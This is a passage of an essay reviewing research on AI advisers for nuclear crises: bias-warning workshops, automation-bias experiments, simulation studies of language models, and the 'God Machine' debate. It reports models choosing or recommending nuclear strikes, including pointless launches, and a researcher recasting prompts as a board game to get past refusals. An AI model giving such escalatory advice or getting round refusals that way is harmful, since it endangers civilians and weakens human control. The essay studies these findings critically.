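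The main weakness of this design is that leaders must be willing to be questioned. Lara admits that having one's beliefs questioned is often unpleasant, and that only people who value an examined life will put up with it. The leaders who most need it are probably not among them. The method is also slow. It might suit a newly elected president with months to practice, but a president with ten minutes left to decide would have time for two or three questions at most.

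A third design asks less of the user. It only flags moments when a known bias might be at work, and it recommends nothing.

### The European Leadership Network's workshop

The European Leadership Network, a group of past, present and future European leaders, has tried out bias warnings of this kind. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop for the network's younger members, including strategic analysts, former military advisers, behavioral scientists and technology developers. The participants chose seven biases, or groups of biases, that they thought mattered most in a nuclear crisis.

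| Bias | What it can do in a nuclear crisis |
|---|---|
| Illusion of control | Leaders escalate because they think they can fine-tune or reverse the results |
| Inherent bad faith | They assume the adversary is lying and dismiss a real peace offer |
| Peaceful defensive images | They see their own mobilization as defensive and the same move by the other side as aggressive |
| Perceptual biases | They fill gaps in unclear evidence with what they expect to see |
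| Interpersonal biases | Groupthink and deference to senior people silence doubters |
| Overconfidence | They trust their own judgment, or their technology, too much |
| Worst-case thinking | They act early against an unlikely threat because being wrong would be so terrible |

These are plausible dangers, but a belief on the list can also be correct. In October 1962 the Soviet foreign minister assured Kennedy that the weapons in Cuba were defensive. Kennedy had seen photographs of the missile sites and rightly did not believe him. A warning about inherent bad faith would have been unhelpful then. The participants had the same difficulty when discussing worst-case thinking, and did not settle how to tell prudence from paranoia.

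Groups then played one crisis three times in a computer simulation. In the first round they had ordinary diplomatic options, intelligence updates and their own discussions. The second added deepfakes, cyber disruption and AI-generated misinformation. The third kept all of these, but before participants discussed the situation and chose, they received the warnings about where bias could enter. Afterward they compared the rounds and discussed whether the warnings had affected their decisions, how the group worked or their sense of the risk.

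Pogrebna and Paul publish no results for the third round, so they give no evidence from it for their claim that well-designed tools can act as "bias disruptors". They do not give the number of participants, how many groups escalated in each round, or any measure of how good the decisions were.

They do report that when the AI decision aid's output matched what a group in the simulation expected, participants took it as confirmation. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one said. When it contradicted them, they were more likely to set it aside than explore it. Some felt it gave them confidence, while others complained that they did not know what it was optimizing for. Graphs and confidence intervals made its output look credible even when its reasoning was hidden. Few groups could point to a moment when someone would stop to ask what the system was assuming or how they would notice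 an error. Participants also noticed that whoever spoke with confidence gained authority.

This selective trust is an important finding if it holds up, but the evidence for it is weak. Much of it is what participants thought real leaders would do, and their own behavior was not measured. They were also at a workshop about bias and had just listed biases, so they were primed to notice them.

Good results in the third round would not have shown that the warnings worked, either, because by then every group had been through the same crisis twice and knew roughly what was coming. No group played a third time without warnings, so nobody could separate the effect of the warnings from that of practice. Pogrebna and Paul rightly call their work a beginning. A proper test would give the warnings to randomly chosen groups, use scenarios that were new to everyone, include both real attacks and false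 alarms, and count mistakes in both directions.

### When the machine disagrees

People can trust a machine too much or too little, and both mistakes have led to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which errors in the Patriot missile system's automated identification, and crews' habit of relying on automatic settings, contributed to three deaths. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

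Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, seven or ten seconds to decide from details of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. An AI system or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer. People did so in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Random advice on a two-way choice contradicts the first answer about half the time, so they gave way in at most a little under half of the disagreements. They changed their answers more often when the task was harder, and less often if they had done well when practising. By that measure a president would be fairly easy to sway, since a missile warning is hard to judge and nobody has had much practice.

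Knowledge and experience of AI also seemed to matter. The estimated chance of following an AI system's advice was 20 percent among people with the least, 25 percent among those in the middle, and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in machines. But their measure counts every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it doesn't show who defers to AI when they shouldn't.

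The newer experiment by Kahn and colleagues comes closer to that question. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI system's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the comparison group. Those percentages are low partly because the advice was right in about half of the trials. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

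Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 44 or 45 percent of trials, and they conclude that aversion to algorithms is much more common than automation bias. This figure is probably misleading. If the advice was right in only half of the trials, people would have rejected about nine-tenths of the correct advice. More likely, many of them already had the right answer, and the study counted keeping it as a rejection. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

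The result about wrong advice is more solid and mildly encouraging. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that an adviser had been extensively tested, and hardly cared whether it was a person or a machine. Officers should behave this way. The cadets' training may be the reason, but they also differed from the public in other ways. They took the test three years later, and they had identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds, while the public had identified 52 percent, barely better than chance.

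Leaders have no guide to check a missile warning against. The experiments also tested individuals with nothing at stake and could not test what happens when a system stays silent about a real problem and people relax. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An excellent adviser might therefore get less scrutiny than a mediocre one, even when it fails.

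Participants in the experiments often deferred to a machine's opinion about an aircraft, whereas the workshop groups tended to dismiss outputs they disliked. These findings are compatible, because the participants in the experiments had no prior view of the aircraft to defend. A leader who has argued for years that a rival is bluffing has a lot invested in that view, and selective trust is likely to be strongest in such cases. It could make an adviser worse than useless, because the leader would become more confident whenever the adviser agreed but would never change course when it disagreed.

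### Ignoring it or obeying it

An AI adviser changes nothing if leaders ignore it, and it is in effect making the decision if they always obey it. To illustrate the range between these extremes with invented numbers, suppose a leader alone would misjudge 10 of every 100 alarms, the adviser would misjudge 5, and their mistakes are independent.

| How the leader treats the adviser | Wrong decisions per 100 alarms |
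|---|---|
| Ignores it | 10 |
| Listens only when it agrees | 10 |
| Gives way in half of all disagreements, at random | 7.5 |
| Gives way to half of its good advice and a tenth of its bad advice | 5.7 |
| Always obeys it | 5 |
| Always knows which of them is right | 0.5 |

Even a fairly discerning leader, who rejects nine-tenths of the bad advice, does slightly worse than one who always obeys. So if the adviser is clearly the better judge, obeying it starts to look responsible. The president would then have only formal control, giving the order after the software, and whoever chose its data and values, had determined what it would be.

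Everyone would like the outcome in the last row, but it is very hard to achieve. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) argues that users of AI usually cannot tell when it is failing. Pilots have warning lights and memorized procedures for known faults, but an AI system can be wildly wrong after a tiny change in its input and still report high confidence. Users therefore rely on a general impression of how reliable it is. Their own skill may also fade. The paper describes students who gave better feedback on one another's work with AI prompts, then did significantly worse once the prompts were removed. Similarly, an officer who has spent a career confirming a machine's assessments may not have Petrov's sense of when one is wrong.

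It is also optimistic to assume that the adviser and the people it advises would make independent mistakes. If the adviser and the president's staff rely on the same satellites, sunlight on clouds could fool both. An enemy would have a strong incentive to look for inputs that deceive the adviser. And if the president, the defense secretary and the top general all consult the same model, their three opinions may all come from that one source.

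Human advisers raise a milder version of this dilemma. Presidents often follow their advice and are still considered in charge, but a president can ask a general for reasons, hear another general disagree and remember who was wrong last time. Software may be able to offer some of these checks, though it can't resign in protest or answer to Congress.

The dilemma is much less severe if the adviser only suggests checks and delays. A president who always follows advice to check the ground radar loses a minute but still decides whether to launch. Bad advice of this kind does little harm if the state's submarines can survive an attack, but it could be disastrous for a state whose weapons can't. The milder dilemma is a good reason to prefer an adviser that asks questions or flags likely bias over one that recommends a course of action, though it doesn't show that questions or flags improve decisions.

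### Would leaders want one?

Supporters of AI advice generally agree that humans must decide. Peters wants commanders to treat a model's forecasts as a "single input" and says it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it can predict an adversary's responses better than humans can. He may be right, but nobody can know whether AI predicts better without a record of its forecasts in real nuclear crises. His planners would also use the tool to learn how far they could push China without provoking a nuclear response. It might stop them from taking a fatal step, or it might encourage a strike they would otherwise have thought too dangerous. Participants in the European Leadership Network's workshop feared that a low estimated probability of conflict would tempt leaders to take more risks.

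*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary by Leo Keay for the British defense think tank RUSI, makes a more modest case. Building on research at King's College London, Keay runs simulated crises hundreds of times under varying conditions to map how a war might escalate, where it might stop and which assumptions matter. He thinks prediction is the wrong standard for judging this work. The simulations could add a lot, because nuclear strategy rests on a handful of historical crises and some small war games. They also avoid much of the dilemma, because analysts can run them in peacetime, argue about the results and throw out the bad ones. The danger is that people will mistake the number of scenarios for strength of evidence, when even a million scenarios from one model all share that model's assumptions. The way models behave in simulated nuclear crises also gives some cause for concern.

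Speed was the most consistent worry at a Federation of American Scientists roundtable in Washington in February 2026, attended by more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks. One panelist argued that "decision latency", the delay before a state responds, can calm a crisis. Diplomatic messages are slow, which gives people time to reconsider. The American military tends to treat delay as a problem to solve. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that AI would "enable and accelerate" decisions while remaining subordinate to humans.

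Whether an AI adviser would give leaders more time to think depends largely on how people use the minutes it saves. If it finishes a ten-minute analysis in two, the president can have eight more minutes to think, or everyone can come to expect an answer eight minutes sooner. AI Frontiers notes that leaders tend to settle on the first ideas they hear, and that many of the most dangerous proposals of the Cuban Missile Crisis came from its frantic early days. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, worries that commanders will choose from menus of algorithm-generated options that leave out more creative solutions. Part of the solution in 1962 was a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey, which a menu of military responses could easily omit.

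AI Frontiers expects that leaders would not consult a machine about a nuclear strike, which would make much of this debate irrelevant. Politicians rarely lack confidence in their own judgment, and only 3 percent of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all the time. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. This is good evidence that governments do not plan to hand over launch decisions, but weaker evidence that they will go without AI advice, because a president does not have to ask the machine personally. According to Kahn and colleagues, American forces in the 2026 war against Iran reportedly used an AI system called Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. A president briefed by officers who rely on such a system is getting its advice secondhand.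 As Shanahan warned, the president may not know this, and any uncertainty in the system's output may have been left out of the briefing. In that case, the officers who prepare the briefing most need to know when to distrust the system, and West Point cadets are a better guide to how those officers might behave than to how a president would.

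## What do AI models recommend in simulated nuclear crises?

Researchers can study what an AI system would contribute to such a briefing more easily than how a president would react to it, because they can put a model through as many invented crises as they like. The first results appeared in 2024. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models act for rival countries in *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024). All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases using nuclear weapons. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a war game between the United States and China, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Xu and colleagues got results similar to Rivera's from 12 newer models in 2025, according to *AI Researchers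 Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

The studies from 2026 are more detailed, and they show fairly clearly that a model's recommendations depend heavily on how the researchers set up the crisis.

### Payne's 21 games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) made headlines after it came out in February 2026. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

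Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn a model assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose what it would actually do, which could be different. The 30 options ran from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne also built in accidents, so any action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

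In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, which begins with a strike on a military target. In 76 percent, at least one side reached the level of threatening the other's cities. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action that an accident made more severe.

These percentages are shares of games, and a game could last 40 turns. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that even the most aggressive model chose an action at or above the tactical level at most 11 percent of the time. That critique also objects that Payne's totals include accidents (there were 46) and that these could only make an action more severe. The 95 percent may also include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon, because Payne counts every option from a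 limited strike upward as use, and two of the higher options are threats. Payne mentions three cases of such threats without any earlier nuclear strike.

No model chose any of the eight options that made a concession, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest option models chose was returning all forces to their positions before the crisis, which made up 6.9 percent of their moves. For a side that had advanced, that would be a retreat, so Payne's statement that no model chose withdrawal is slightly too strong. Still, no losing side offered the other anything to end the crisis, as Kennedy did when he secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

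Deadlines reversed the results. Nine games had no deadline except the 40-turn limit, while 12 had a deadline between turns 12 and 20. The wins in the table exclude games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Reached nuclear use | Reached threats against cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% |
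| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 kept choosing restraint even when it was losing, and its opponents took advantage. It reached the level of nuclear use in every game with a deadline. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn and wrote in its reasoning that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It chose a tactical nuclear strike and won.

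The other models' forecasts were usually fairly good, but they missed this change and predicted that GPT-5.2 would go on as before. In one game, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional attack on the turn when GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes. This is a reason to worry about using an AI adviser to forecast a rival's behavior, because a forecast based on a rival's past restraint is most dangerous when the rival is about to abandon it.

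### What it took to win

Payne's rules explain some of this behavior. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more severe action gained territory, and the gain grew with the gap between the two actions. A side that conceded therefore lost territory unless the other side conceded at least as much. A lead of five points won the game outright, and at a deadline the side with more territory won. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the scoring did not count civilian deaths. Under these rules, refusing to concede may show only that the models understood the game.

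The last turn before a deadline was especially artificial because the other side had no later turn in which to retaliate. Real leaders have no such final turn, and fear of what happens afterward is most of what deters them.

The deadline games differed in more than timing. One briefing said defeat would destroy the nation's political system and "all options must be considered". Another claimed that whoever struck first would probably survive. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario. GPT-5.2 may have been responding to the higher stakes at least as much as to the deadline.

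But the rules can't be the whole explanation. When GPT-5.2 played itself under the same rules without a deadline, neither side went further in 40 turns than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute and let them set their own goals. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players started using nuclear weapons. The analysts ran each version only a few times and didn't name the models. Their players could also describe any move they liked, whereas Payne's chose from a menu. League and Dawson say they don't know which difference between the two studies mattered.

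Another explanation is the models' training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, and express their doubts only in private. A model trained on public texts would therefore get a distorted picture of how leaders think. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by retraining a model on different texts.

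In an AI adviser, the possible effect of goals seems to me the more troubling of the two. A government at war would ask its adviser how to win, or how to avoid losing, and that is close to the instruction that preceded nuclear use in League and Dawson's third version.

### The same question five times

A benchmark published in August 2026 by Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, came closer to testing advice. It asks a model to recommend one course of action for a country in a single situation, with no opponent and no score. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The rest cover arms control, stopping other countries' nuclear programs, and deciding whether to start one. The researchers varied the country and sometimes added sentences to the scenario, then ran every version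 five times on each of eight models, which produced about 380,000 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of responses that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these responses recommended only a threat. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in as many as 2 percent of its responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

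This looks very different from Payne's 95 percent, but the two figures measure different things. A Payne game gave two players many chances to reach nuclear use, while each benchmark response is a single decision. The benchmark also doesn't reward escalation with territory. Still, nuclear threats are not harmless, and officials who often consulted any of these models would see them presented as a fairly ordinary option.

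The models were also inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all matched only 43 percent of the time. The figure was 25 percent for DeepSeek and 72 percent for Gemini. On 24 percent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others, although only the order of the options and the randomness in how models produce text had changed.

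Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five when asked a particular question. If five aides ask it separately, the chance that at least one gets that recommendation is about 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵). An aide who already favors the threat could keep asking until the model recommends it.

Some of the inconsistency comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Jensen and colleagues set it to 1. A lower value would probably make the answers more repeatable, but it would not make them better founded. A model split between two options would give the same one each time, which would hide the split from the user. Consistent models also aren't necessarily cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it recommended both nuclear use and no escalation more often than any other model did.

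Asking the model five times and showing officials all five answers would be more honest, but repetition can't remove a bias that affects every answer.

### Which country is asking

The models' answers also depended on which country they were advising. On average, they recommended nuclear options 31 percent of the time for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States, in otherwise identical situations. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often for North Korea. The eighth, Claude, recommended them more often for France and Pakistan.

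Jensen and colleagues rightly avoid calling this prejudice. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so advice that takes its policy into account might reasonably differ from advice for India. In a smaller sample of responses that the researchers read closely, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. But a model that repeats a country's existing doctrine does little to correct it, and leaders with a dangerous doctrine may need advice that is critical of it.

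Added sentences had smaller effects. Some versions stated that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. These versions increased nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. When the added text mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations clearly increased, by 5.4 points. Neither version clearly reduced nuclear recommendations for any model.

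A multiple-choice test can also force a model into an answer it would not otherwise give. To check this, the researchers repeated a sample of the prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option and asked models that chose it to propose an alternative. Models chose it in 12 of 64 responses on escalation and 28 of 72 on the other subjects. The two specialists who had written the scenarios compared each of these 40 alternatives with the answers the same model usually gave. At least one specialist judged 28 of them closest to the model's most common answer, and both did so for 20. Of the 12 that neither specialist judged closest to that answer, eight moved toward restraint or cooperation and four toward force. Only one of the 40 alternatives included anything nuclear.

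The fixed options probably had little effect on the answers about escalation but distorted those about arms control. In the main test, GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate with arms control about 70 percent of the time. When models could reject both options, they did so in 14 of 24 arms control responses, and each time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Most real arms control agreements work that way, so some of the refusals in the main test may have occurred because it allowed only yes or no.

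### Asking in Japanese

In the most extreme of these tests, the model acts as an adviser and launching always wins. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, ran this test on March 1, 2026, and included some models newer than GPT-5.2, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Pro 3.1. In the last round of a contest over a resource, the model advises the only country with nuclear weapons. Touchent tells the model that the country's leaders expect to win, that a launch would eliminate the other country and win immediately, and that retaliation is impossible, but doesn't mention civilians or morality. Touchent presented the scenario as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

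The table shows how often four of the nine models recommended a launch, first in English and then in Japanese. Each figure is a share of 30 runs.

| Model | Country is losing | Country is level | Country is already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90%, 43% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97%, 90% | 93%, 17% | 40%, 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 53%, 13% |
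| GPT-5.2 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 93% | 100%, 97% |

In the last column, a launch is pointless because the country will win anyway. GPT-5.2 and three models not shown here still recommended one every time in English, and Japanese prompts made little difference to them. Japanese mattered for models that didn't always recommend a launch in English, but changing the language didn't affect them all the same way. When the country was already winning, French prompts cut Claude Sonnet's rate of recommending a launch from 40 percent to zero but raised Gemini Pro's from 53 to 100 percent.

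Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. The model recommended a launch in 93 percent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. Touchent concludes that the language of the reasoning drives the effect. The comparison is fair, but the ordinary English prompt, with no instruction about reasoning, had led the model to recommend a launch in only 40 percent of runs. Reasoning in Japanese barely changed that rate, and telling the model to write out its analysis in English more than doubled it. An official could easily add such an instruction to a prompt without expecting it to affect the advice.

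The Japanese answers more often used moral language, such as references to millions of lives. Even among the English runs in which the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet recommended a launch in 1 of the 13 that used moral language and 11 of the 17 that didn't. This suggests that the model can produce moral objections that an English prompt doesn't always bring out. It doesn't show that the moral language caused the restraint, because the model produced both together and Touchent chose which words counted as moral language after reading the answers.

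### Asking for restraint

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested whether wording could also make a model less aggressive. Their July 2025 test used a version of Rivera's war game, in which one model acts for eight countries over 14 simulated days. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be hard to restrain. Every action had a score, from −2 for steps such as peace negotiations to 60 for nuclear escalation.

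The simplest change, lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly 0, cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. Asking the model to write down how it would balance its aims against the risk of provoking others cut the score by 28 percent, and asking it to write down ways to de-escalate cut it by 57 percent. Giving it a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 percent, much less than either writing task did.

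With the de-escalation instruction, nuclear actions fell to zero, from an average of 0.08 per country in each run, or about six across all ten runs. This is encouraging, but nuclear actions were already so rare that ten runs are too few to show that the risk is gone.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security work are premature. Their experiment is too limited to support that conclusion, because it tested one small, now old model and measured only how much the countries escalated. A country that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they didn't measure whether countries achieved their aims. Calmer advice could be worse if following it persuaded an aggressor that threats work.

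An instruction is also a weak safeguard because whoever writes the prompt can change it. A leader who finds the adviser too cautious could ask an aide to replace the sentence about de-escalation with one about national survival.

### Playing a leader and advising one

Payne says nobody proposes letting such models make nuclear decisions, but he argues in *Shall we play a game?* (2026) that the results matter because models are starting to support human strategists. However, his models were playing leaders with characters he had assigned. One was cautious but worried about looking weak, and the other was cunning, unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. Some of the study's most striking lines, in which a model describes its unpredictability as a tool, partly repeat the character description in its briefing. The characters don't explain everything, because each model played both leaders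 and kept much of its own style in each.

An AI adviser would have no reputation to defend, and a human could reject its recommendations. AI advisers designed to ask questions or flag possible bias don't recommend actions, and none of these studies tested one. The studies also didn't test whether people decide better or worse after seeing a model's answers.

One of Payne's scenarios comes close to the problem Petrov faced. According to the briefing, intelligence agencies had high confidence that the enemy was about to launch. In one game, Claude pointed out that another part of the briefing gave the intelligence only moderate confidence. It wrote that acting on a mistake could start the war it was trying to prevent, and it returned its forces to their starting positions. It later escalated and won. In another game of the same scenario, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn.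 A president would want an adviser as cautious as Claude was at first, but two games can't show how often either model would behave that way.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently across three of these studies, all from 2026, which shows how hard it is to describe a model's tendencies. It recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of responses on the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues. In Payne's games, it reached the level of nuclear use in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. In Touchent's test, it recommended a launch in at least 93 percent of runs in every scenario and language. Someone who read only one of these studies might call the model restrained or reckless and be badly wrong about how it would act in another crisis. Companies have since replaced these models, so the exact rates may not apply to the systems that governments would use now.

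There is also no agreed standard for judging the models' recommendations. Jensen and colleagues chose not to grade the answers because experts disagree about what a state should do in such situations, and because the researchers had no human answers for comparison. A model that never recommends a nuclear threat would look safe, but it could still give bad advice if deterrence sometimes requires such threats, which strategists have argued about since the 1940s. Payne's win rate is no better a standard because his rules could reward a country for destroying another's cities.

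These models don't meet even the more modest requirement of consistency. An adviser whose recommendation changes with the language, an extra sentence or a second attempt might prevent a disastrous decision in one crisis and cause one in the next. Because leaders nearly always decide against using nuclear weapons anyway, it would have many more chances to cause a launch than to prevent one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader would wrongly launch in 10 of 1,000 crises. An adviser that prevented half of those launches would avert 5. If it also talked the leader into a launch in just 1 percent of the other 990 crises, it would cause about 10 new ones, raising the total to about 15. To reduce the danger, it would have to cause wrongful launches in fewer than about 5 of those 990 crises, and tests in which models give different answers on a second attempt can't establish a rate that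 low.

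## Should a machine be able to block a catastrophic decision?

A leader can ignore an AI adviser but not a machine that blocks the decision. In principle, such a machine could stop a leader who knows the facts and doesn't care about the victims, and whom advice would hardly affect. Most of the debate about whether it would be acceptable has concerned the God Machine.

In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, Savulescu and Persson (2012) imagined a future in which genetically modified brain cells emit light signals, a successor to the mobile phone network picks them up, and a computer uses them to monitor everyone's thoughts, desires and intentions. The computer can change these within nanoseconds without the person noticing. It acts only to prevent gravely immoral behavior, such as murder, torture and rape. When someone is about to decide on such an act, or has just decided on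 one, the computer makes them change their mind or forget the idea.

The machine leaves everything else alone, so people could still steal small things or cheat on their taxes. Persson and Savulescu set this limit because they think interfering with freedom is bad in itself and can be justified only by preventing something worse. When they returned to the machine in 2016, they wrote that it is unlikely to exist in the foreseeable future, if ever. They use it to ask whether there is any good reason for the horror most people feel at the idea. They don't count it as moral enhancement, because it doesn't make anyone want to do the right thing.

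In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) writes as if Persson and Savulescu wanted the machine built, and quotes their support for moral bioenhancement as if it were about the machine. But he also has a fair complaint. Their 2008 paper called for moral enhancement strong enough to ensure that nobody caused a catastrophe with weapons of mass destruction. Better motives could only make such a catastrophe less likely, while a machine that blocked the decision might ensure that it never happened, which brings the thought experiment closer to the paper's aim than any drug.

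### The locked room

The God Machine is based on a 1969 argument by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt against the principle of alternate possibilities, which holds that you are responsible for an action only if you could have done something else. In Persson and Savulescu's version, a mechanism in your brain would force you to decide rightly if you started to decide wrongly. In the example, you weigh the reasons and decide rightly by yourself, so the mechanism never does anything. You could not have decided wrongly, but you seem to deserve as much credit as someone without the mechanism, because you reached the decision in exactly the same way. If so, the principle is false. The God Machine would put everyone in this position with respect to murder, and most people would never set it off.

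Harris compares this to a case of John Locke's, in which a man stays in a room to talk to someone, unaware that the door is locked. The man stays willingly, but he isn't free to leave. Persson and Savulescu agree that he can't leave, but say that he still stays freely, since he would have had the same reasons to stay if the door had been open. They add a case in which you could check whether the door is locked, but don't bother because you want to stay anyway. You freely chose not to check, and it would be odd if whether you stayed freely depended on whether the door was locked.

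Harris also claims that giving up the principle means giving up the idea that people have a duty to do something only if they are able to do it. This doesn't follow, because you might have a duty to stay in the locked room and be able to stay, even though you have no alternative.

Harris has better examples of people who lose something they never try to use. Suppose the authorities have secretly cancelled your passport. You never travel, so you never find out, but you still take comfort in a freedom you no longer have. Or suppose a seriously ill patient has saved up painkillers in case life becomes unbearable, and the God Machine replaces them with sugar pills. The patient dies naturally without taking any. Harris thinks both people have suffered a real loss, and that he would too if the machine erased his knowledge of Italian overnight and he died before he next needed it.

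These examples show that losing an option can harm people who never use it, but not that an idle machine makes anyone less responsible for what they do. People may reasonably claim a right to travel, to speak Italian and to have some control over their own death. Nobody has a right to commit murder, so it's much less clear what people lose by being unable to commit it.

Harris thinks that a machine that keeps people from doing wrong takes away their moral choice. In his view, being good means using evidence and argument to choose not to do wrong, so someone the machine stops is not being good. In his book he added that the machine would keep people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from smaller ones. They cite Ivan Karamazov, who asks in Dostoevsky's novel why anyone should need to know good and evil if that knowledge requires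 the torture of a child. Specker and colleagues quote the 2012 paper's blunter answer, that people are not free to commit serious crimes even now, and that the absence of victims would outweigh any further loss of freedom.

Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, suggests that an Aristotelian reading of the "freedom to fall" might escape the God Machine argument. But Pugh thinks defenders of this reading would still have to explain why that freedom is worth more than people behaving well. This seems very hard to do for mass killing.

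Persson and Savulescu acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with law, which is that people can break a law and risk the punishment but could not disobey the machine. In July 1944 German officers tried to kill Hitler with a bomb that killed four other people instead. A God Machine might well have stopped them. It would also have stopped the murders that made them want to kill him, if it covered everyone. A machine that covered only some people could protect a tyrant from his own officers.

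### Removing an intention

Young (2020), in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, questions whether the story is intelligible, given standard views of how beliefs and desires lead people to form intentions and act on them. Suppose Smith wants Jones dead and believes he could kill him with the gun on the table. If the machine removes only Smith's intention, the same desire and belief could produce it again a moment later. If the machine also removes the desire or the belief, it changes much more of Smith's mind than one decision. Young also questions how Smith could form the intention at all, because everyone in the story knows about the machine, and it is hard to intend something you know you can't do.

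Young points out that Jones, the intended victim, would also know about the machine. He would have no reason to fear the gun, and might feel much as people do when watching a horror film. But he would probably learn that Smith wanted to kill him, which would be bad for their relationship.

Young also doubts that anyone in a world with the machine could deserve praise for not committing murder. In the real world, such restraint can earn praise because people know they could have done otherwise. Persson and Savulescu can reply that what matters is how you actually reached your decision. But the machine works without anyone noticing, so you could never be sure you had reached it by yourself. In the 2012 paper, people called Freedom Lovers sign up for moral enhancement so that the machine will never need to stop them. Young doubts that this would make them completely free, since they still couldn't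 choose a gravely immoral act.

Young argues that any technology that intervenes directly in people's moral lives has to overcome these objections. They are reasons to doubt that the God Machine is a complete and coherent story, but they are weaker reasons to allow a massacre, because losing some grounds for praising people who don't kill would be a small loss compared with the massacre itself.

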